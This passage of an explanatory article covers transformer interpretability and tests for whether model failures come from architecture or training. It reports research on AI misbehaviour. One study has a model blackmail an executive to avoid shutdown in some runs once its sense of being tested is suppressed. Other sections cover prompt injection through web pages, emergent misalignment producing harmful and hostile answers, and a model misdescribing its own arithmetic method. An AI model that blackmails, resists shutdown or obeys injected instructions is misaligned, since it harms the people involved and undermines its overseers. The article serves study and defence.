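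Two numbers are enough to store three features in this way. Let "dog" be the direction (1, 0), "car" (−0.5, 0.87) and "boat" (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at equal angles. To read a feature, a later neuron takes the dot product of the activations with its direction and applies ReLU:

| In the image | Activations | "Dog" | "Car" | "Boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
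| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A network that represents three features with two numbers can tell them apart perfectly as long as only one is present. If a dog and a car appear together, both signals are only half as strong. With thousands of numbers, a huge number of directions are almost at right angles to each other, so they interfere much less.

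Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so ablating it could affect how the network handles both cats and cars. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the weight between them could represent any of 25 connections between features.

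In a transformer's residual stream, the individual numbers are even less meaningful. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives a network some reason to store a feature in a single neuron. But no such operation acts on the residual stream, because every block first multiplies it by a grid of weights. Suppose we change the first two numbers in the embedding of "Paris" from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and those for "is" from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). If we adjust all the grids to match, the toy model gives exactly the same probabilities, but no single number stands for "Paris" any more. Training has little reason to prefer the tidy version. (Some training methods do favour certain axes slightly.)

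Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single numbers. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that learns a long list of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. People or other models then label each direction from the texts that activate it most.

### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Attention heads are another starting point, because they are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information between tokens. The best-known circuit made of heads, the induction head, needs two heads in different layers to continue "A B … A" with "B".

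Take the text "A B C A". The first head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector for B then also contains the information "comes after A". In a later layer, the second head computes a query from the last A that matches any key containing "comes after A". If a match scores 5 and everything else 0, the attention weights are:

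| Token | A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the first head | – | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" |
| Score in the second head | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The second head then copies B's identity to the last position, which raises B's score as the next token. This works for any A and B, including combinations that never occurred in training.

One standard layer isn't enough for this, because a head computes its score from the query of one token and the key of another. Before any other head has run, the key of B contains nothing about the token before B.

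Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, investigated how much induction heads contribute to *in-context learning*, which they define as a model getting better at predicting a text as it processes more of it. They measured this improvement as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and tracked it in 34 transformers during training. They identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can continue only by copying.

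In models with at least two layers, the difference in loss between early and late parts of a text rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in models with one layer.

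Two events can coincide without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" design, each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's, in a learned proportion. This makes the first head unnecessary, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than they did without the change. A smeared key is in effect a convolution over two tokens, so the short convolutions in some current language models could serve the same purpose.

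The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing a single head. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. The evidence is weaker for small models with feed-forward blocks, and mostly correlational for large models, where the researchers had no ablations. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found induction heads with more abstract functions, including one that attends to the matching word in another language when the model translates. This makes it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but a few selected heads are not enough to establish it.

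### What an attention map leaves out

Attention weights are easy to draw as a map, with lines from each token to the tokens it attends to. People often read such a map as an explanation of the model's answer.

The map shows how much of each value the head takes, but not what the value contains. If the value of "Paris" in the toy model were (0, 0) instead of (1, 0), "in" would still give it 58% of its attention, but the probability of "France" would fall from 74% to 9%. Real heads often give most of their attention to the first token when there is nothing useful to bring in, and that token's value may contribute very little.

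A token's vector can also contain information from other tokens. The second head in the induction circuit attends to B because the first head has added the information "comes after A" to B's vector. The second head's attention map alone would show strong attention from A to B, but not the reason for it.

Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that text classifiers with attention often gave nearly the same prediction when very different attention weights replaced the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a trained model might not ever produce weights that were constructed for a single example. Both points are compatible with using attention maps to find candidates for patching, as long as researchers then do the patching.

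### Parts that stand in for each other

A head may be important even if ablating it changes nothing. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, the model still did well, because other heads that had contributed little before copied the name instead.

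Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right name, and a second adds nothing while the first is active but 2.5 when the first is removed. Removing only the first head lowers the score by 0.5, and removing only the second has no effect. Removing both lowers it by the full 3. Investigators should therefore ablate suspected parts in groups as well as individually, and measure what each part contributes during a normal run.

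Conversely, ablation can raise a measure of in-context learning without making a model better at using the text. Olsson and colleagues found, for example, that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They explain that the damaged models got worse at predicting some tokens in the normal way, so copying could help more.

### Tracing features through current models

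In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace a behaviour through features instead of heads and neurons. The researchers replace the feed-forward blocks with a network of sparse features and calculate, for one prompt, how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Because the graph describes the model with these replacements, it is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing features in the original.

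When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". In another example, the model added two numbers along parallel paths, one for the approximate sum and one for the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. The tracing method takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another.

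In a study published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to several larger Claude models. The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how strongly the residual stream pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

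Across 50 questions of this type, exchanging the intermediate concepts produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This exchange took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. That makes it less likely that the exchange worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

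Most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the activations for each intermediate concept by a separate method and found that the lens directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of their variation. Swapping only the part along the lens directions changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, while swapping all the rest did so in 28%. To check whether the rest had acted indirectly, through the lens directions, they repeated the second swap while holding the concept's lens directions at their original values. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

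The lens also shows the steps of some computations in order. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top word was 21 at first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps like these a model can do.

To see what else depends on these directions, the researchers removed the ten strongest at every token across a range of layers. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the questions with an unspoken intermediate step dropped to near zero. The model still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had to keep fewer results in its activations.

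Gurnee and colleagues interpret the directions as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of the human brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea with the difference between a thought we can describe and the automatic control of breathing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache find many parallels between the model and the brain. But they also point out that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which is largely absent in the model, and that the directions use the same neurons as the model's other computations.

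In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the prompt. It blackmailed the executive in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 (7%) when the researchers removed the directions for such words. Suspecting a test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still didn't blackmail anyone in the other 167 runs.

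### When a tidy example covers few cases

Published examples are usually the ones that worked best, so they can make a method seem much more reliable than it is. Gurnee and colleagues show that replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all at once. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. The replacement succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries, the category of the example, and poorly for number words.

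The researchers who developed attribution graphs also reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successful cases don't explain the model's behaviour on the other three quarters.

The Jacobian lens has gaps that affect any search for dangerous behaviour. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. For example, the lens shows no numbers when the model breaks lines at the right length, but it does show them when someone asks the model how long a line is. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might go undetected in the same way.

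Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in the commentary that he is persuaded models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he takes no strong position on whether it is comparable to a global workspace. He has replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to miss important things and give false positives, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses. That seems right, because finding a word in the lens completes only the second of the four steps.

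### Do findings carry over to other architectures?

If every architecture solved tasks in its own way, researchers would have to start their analysis again with each new design. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG and a ResNet, but they call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only convolutional networks.

Comparing a convolutional network with a transformer is harder, because their activations don't correspond one to one. Raghu and colleagues solved this in 2021 by calculating how similar each layer's activations were for every pair of images, then checking whether the same pairs were similar in both of the layers being compared. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's. The transformer's last layers resembled none of the ResNet's. The transformer's representations also changed less from layer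 to layer.

High similarity on such a measure doesn't show that two networks use the same circuits. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would both respond to many of the same photographs. Telling them apart would require testing each on images such as a shaved dog or a fur coat.

Wang, Ge and colleagues reported in 2024 that most features they found with sparse autoencoders were similar in Mamba, a state-space model, and a transformer. Mamba also had a circuit for induction that resembled the one in transformers, except that Mamba stores information about a token in its state at the next token's position. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau used patching to find where Mamba recalls facts. As in transformers, the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name, and later layers at the end of the prompt. So models that move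 information between tokens in quite different ways can learn similar solutions, at least for these simple tasks.

Patching carries over to hybrid models more easily than attention maps do. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers have attention weights that an investigator could display in the usual way. Information can also travel between tokens through the other 69, so a missing line on an attention map is weak evidence that two tokens aren't connected. Patching still works in those layers because the investigator can copy a recurrent layer's state from one run to another. Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B may also be relevant. The previous generation, Qwen3.5, was a hybrid, and if Qwen 3.6 27B is one too, the findings he replicated aren't limited to models that use attention in every layer.

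For looped models, investigators can apply the logit lens after each pass, as in the study of eight such models described earlier. Ablation needs more care because the passes share weights. Ouro-1.4B uses the same weights in all four of its passes, so removing a head removes it from every pass. The head may do something useful in the first pass and nothing in the last, so the investigator has to ablate or patch it in one pass at a time to see what it does in each.

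## Testing whether a failure comes from the architecture

Removing a part of a trained network can show what that part does, but not whether different training would have produced the same part. Three tests help to separate the effects of architecture and training:

| Test | What changes | If the failure disappears | If the failure remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The data or training method, with the same architecture | The architecture doesn't prevent correct behaviour | Some other training might still work |
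| Redesign | The architecture, with the same training | The old design contributed to the failure, at least with this training | The training may be the cause, or both designs may share the weakness |
| Intervention | One component inside the trained model | The component contributes to the failure in this model | Other components may have taken over |

However often retraining fails, it can't prove that the architecture makes correct behaviour impossible. That takes a calculation like the one for XOR.

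An architecture can also make a failure likely but not inevitable, in which case either retraining or redesign may fix it. Redesign rarely isolates the architecture's effect, because the new architecture may also use more computation or suit the training settings better. Intervening on a component doesn't show why training produced it.

An easier check to run before the other three is whether the same model succeeds with a different prompt or when it can write out its working.

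### Miscounted letters

Language models often miscount the letters in a word. The usual explanation is that they receive tokens such as "berry" rather than letters. (The tokeniser isn't part of the network, but designers choose it before training, so replacing it counts as a redesign.) The rival explanation is that models learn which letters a word contains but don't learn to count them reliably.

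*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models from the time of GPT-4o. When the models counted a letter in a word, the number of tokens in the word had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). The number of times the letter occurred had a stronger negative correlation (−0.31). When the models had to find the first occurrence of a letter, they tended to do worse if it was inside a longer token (−0.23). Tokenization therefore seems to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

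*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed et al., 2026) asked eight open models how long various words were. When the models answered without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so the tokeniser may not be the cause. Comparing words with random strings of the same length gives better evidence. The random strings had fewer letters per token (1.9 instead of 3.2) and were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. Another 172 comparisons showed no clear difference.

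Researchers can redesign a model by training it on bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each English letter takes one byte. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models and ordinary ones on about the same amount of text. On CUTE, a test with tasks such as inserting and swapping letters, the 3-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.9% and the ordinary one 80.8%.

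The gap can't be explained by the extra computation the byte model does because the same text gives it about four times as many tokens. The smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2% using about a quarter as much computation per text as the large ordinary model. But the byte models also had extra embeddings for groups of letters and a different training procedure, so the tokeniser may not account for the whole difference.

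Other byte models do much worse. The one in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) inserted letters correctly in 7.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for a model with ordinary tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that converting a model with 27 billion parameters from tokens to bytes raised its score for inserting letters from 21% to 44%. The original model reached 85% when it wrote out its reasoning, so this helped more than replacing the tokeniser.

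The same is true of counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six recent models, whose accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3% with reasoning on. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 never gave the right number of w's in the invented word "waspbewwy" in 100 attempts, but it was right every time with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were always right in both settings because they usually spelled the word out in their answers. Spelling a word out splits it into much smaller tokens, often single letters, which the model can count.

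Evidence from inside the network supports the rival explanation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that answered little better than chance. At most layers, a simple classifier could read the correct count from the activations with more than 80% accuracy, but the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer.

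*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a flaw in such tests. Only fairly long words can contain the same letter three times, so a classifier can partly guess the count from the word's length. Datta and colleagues also selected words by their letter counts, so their figure may be too high. But even when *Character Information in Language Models* balanced word length, its classifiers could predict the counts from 14 of 16 models better than chance.

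Some models may have learned only the best-known example. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s...* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed this test but counted two r's in "cranberry" instead of three. Tokenisation makes the task harder, but a model can overcome this by spelling out the word, and training largely determines whether it does.

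### Facts missed in the middle of a long text

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made a different weakness widely known. Models used a fact most reliably when it was near the beginning or end of a long input, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped.

One proposed cause is the causal mask. Suppose a text has four tokens, and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. The table shows how much of the last token's vector comes from each position:

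| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with half of each vector kept from the layer before | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Every token can attend to token 1, so in the second layer token 1's content arrives both directly and through other tokens. The last row adds a simple residual connection, which preserves more of the last token's own content and produces the U shape.

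*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this pattern for deep networks and finds it before any training or position encoding takes effect. Standard training didn't remove it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds position encoding to the analysis and finds that it competes with the effects of the mask and the residual connections. Neither result establishes how accurate a model will be, since a position with little average influence can still matter a great deal when a head has learned to search for the fact stored there.

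Models may instead learn the pattern from their training data. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), accuracy became U-shaped when the training data had some uneven distributions of answer positions, but not when it favoured no position. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports that training models to recall a whole text favoured the beginning, training them to recall recent information favoured the end, and training them on both produced the U.

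Further training can reduce the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B further on questions whose answers lay in short passages anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model was much better at using information in the middle of a long text. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that more training on long texts had a similar effect on a Tencent model.

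Comparing models with different designs can also help show whether a failure comes from the architecture. The 2025 paper found weaker position effects in encoder–decoder models, whose encoders have no causal mask. Another test is to change a model's activations directly. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) traces part of the position effect to individual dimensions of the activations whose values rise or fall steadily with position, and reduces the effect by rescaling one of them.

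Current models still make less use of information in the middle of long inputs, though to very different degrees. *General Decision Models* (2026) found in October that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 used evidence in the middle least. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems in inputs of about 64,000 tokens. A Qwen model solved 94% of the problems when they were at the end and none when they were in the middle, while GLM-4.7-FlashX fell from 90% to 56%. If both models use a causal mask, as nearly all current language models do, the mask alone can't explain why one model's accuracy fell so much more than the other's.

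Models don't always do worst with the middle of a text. *MGAL* (2026) found that most models asked to choose a document's missing sentence did best when it belonged in the middle, and attributes this to superficial clues in the surrounding text. The architecture seems to give models a tendency to neglect the middle, which training can strengthen or largely remove.

### Attention piling up on the first token

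When a head has nothing useful to bring in, it often attends mostly to the first token, which is then called an *attention sink*.

The proposed mechanism is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head always has to attend to something. Suppose none of 1,000 tokens is relevant to a head, and it gives them all a score of 0. It then adds the average of 1,000 values to the residual stream. If the first token scores 10 instead, it gets 96% of the weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value is usually much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds very little.

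The causal mask makes the first token suitable for this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can attend to the first token, whose vector never receives information from other tokens.

Attention sinks may not be a failure. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help a model by preventing "over-mixing", in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too similar. They found that the number of layers, the length of the texts, and the way developers pack texts together for training all affect the sinks. Training therefore influences how strong a sink becomes, even when the architecture stays the same.

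*Gated attention* is a redesign that gives each head another way to add nothing. It multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that this reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. This is good evidence that sinks form largely because ordinary heads have no other way to add nothing. Wang and colleagues note that Qwen3.5 uses gated attention, and the extra softmax term in gpt-oss-120b has a similar purpose.

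Sinks can still cause trouble. Barbero and colleagues mention links to security problems and to difficulties storing numbers at low precision. But removing a sink from a trained model is risky because the model has learned to rely on it, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks also carry information about the whole input.

Removing attention sinks doesn't necessarily help a model use the middle of a long text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats uneven use of a long text as a separate problem and measures it by subtracting a model's recall of facts at the opening from its recall of facts near the question.

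### Facts learned in one direction only

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), models given the description were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

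The proposed explanation is that the failure comes from the causal mask combined with next-token prediction. In the example, the name comes before the film title, so training adjusts the weights to predict the title from the name but never requires the network to predict the name from the title. The rival explanation is that the training texts are the problem, and that the same network could learn both directions if the texts presented both.

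Retraining supports the rival explanation. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. The example then also appears as "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions, with no change to the architecture.

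*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares two models on a reversed task. GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in texts, was right about 80% of the time, while Llama was never right. This comparison alone can't show whether the training or the attention caused the difference, because GLM differs from Llama in both. But a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points, so the failure wasn't a fixed property of the model.

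Golovneva and colleagues expect the problem to persist even in models trained on the whole internet, because many facts are so rare that they appear in only one direction. This is hard to test in a current chatbot, which may have learned a well-known fact in both directions or may look the answer up on the web. A clean test requires invented facts and the ability to fine-tune the model on them. Researchers were still studying the effect in 2026, for example in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

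### Instructions hidden in data

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the page may contain a sentence worded as an instruction. The assistant should treat this sentence as part of the page, but sometimes follows the instruction instead. This problem is known as *prompt injection*.

The architectural explanation is that a standard transformer receives the company's prompt, the user's request and the web page as a single sequence of tokens. A given token has the same embedding whichever source it comes from, and the same layers process every token. The rival explanation is that models could tell the sources apart but haven't learned to do so reliably.

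*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposes a way to measure how well a model separates the two. Researchers place a short extra request once in the instructions and once in the data, then compare the outputs. If the request has the same effect in both places, the model's *separation score* is low. A system that simply joins the two texts scores 0, because its input doesn't show where one ends and the other begins.

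Real chat software inserts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give some sources priority over others. Retraining can therefore improve the separation between instructions and data without changing the architecture. It doesn't guarantee this separation, because no operation in the network stops a token in the data from influencing the answer as an instruction would.

An attention mask can't simply block this influence, since a model has to use the page to summarise it. A redesign can at least label the data more clearly. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes embedding each token differently depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. The network then receives the distinction at every token, but it still has to learn how to use it.

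Developers still monitor chains of thought for prompt injection, so they evidently don't consider the problem solved. The shared stream of tokens makes prompt injection possible, but how often it succeeds against a given model also depends on the model's training and the software around it.

### The same architecture with different behaviour

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then also gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. The broad change didn't occur when they trained the same architecture on the same code, but with requests in which the user said the insecure code was for a security class.

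*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives figures for Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They then tried to repair the model by adding a vector associated with honesty to its activations:

| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Score on a test of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
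| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| After fine-tuning, with the added vector | 24.2% | 79.4% |

All three versions have the same architecture. The repaired model was more honest than the original but still gave many misaligned answers, so the vector overcorrected one effect of the fine-tuning but did not reverse them all.

The model's earlier training matters as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. None of this rules out an influence from architecture. Researchers would have to give several architectures the same training to find out whether a different one would react less strongly.

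These results bear on claims that transformers lie, scheme or hallucinate because of their architecture. If dishonesty followed from the architecture alone, changing only the weights couldn't have moved the honesty score by ten points. Listing many transformers that have lied isn't enough to show that the architecture is the cause, because those models also share much of their training data and many training methods.

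The claim that the architecture causes hallucination, which means stating false information as fact, has slightly more support, because a language model must give some probability to its possible next tokens even when it has no reliable information. But "I don't know" also consists of tokens, and training affects how likely the model is to choose them. Showing that the architecture is responsible would require a proof that no setting of the weights prevents hallucination, or at least a comparison in which models with other architectures don't hallucinate after the same training.

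### Diagnosing a new failure

TechRadar also asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended walking, while Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car has to be there. Someone might conclude from the first two answers that transformers can't take the purpose of an action into account.

1. **Repeat the test.** A single answer may be an accident of sampling, so each model should get the question many times in new conversations. It should also get variants, such as taking a bicycle to a repair shop. Grok mentioned that the car-wash question had become a popular test, so its correct answer may say little about how it handles similar questions.
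2. **Look for a mechanism.** The question is short, so no fact can get lost in the middle. It doesn't depend on single letters, and all its text comes from the user. It takes only about two steps of reasoning, which recent models can often do in one pass. None of the architectural weaknesses above fits.
3. **Change the prompt.** The tester can ask the model to list what has to be at the car wash before it answers. If it then recommends driving, the same network can solve the problem.
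4. **Retrain an open model that makes the same mistake.** Developers can fine-tune it on other questions in which the obvious answer defeats the purpose, and then test it on the car wash. If it succeeds, its architecture wasn't the obstacle.
5. **Redesign or intervene only if there is still a reason to.** Training a second architecture on the same data is expensive, and so far nothing suggests which part of the design to change. In an open model, patching could show whether the network represents the need for the car and then fails to use it.

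Two products with undisclosed architectures gave a wrong answer in one informal test. So far, nothing links the mistake to their architecture, and a learned tendency to recommend walking for short distances is the more likely cause. If the mistake persisted after steps 3 and 4, this conclusion would need to be reconsidered.
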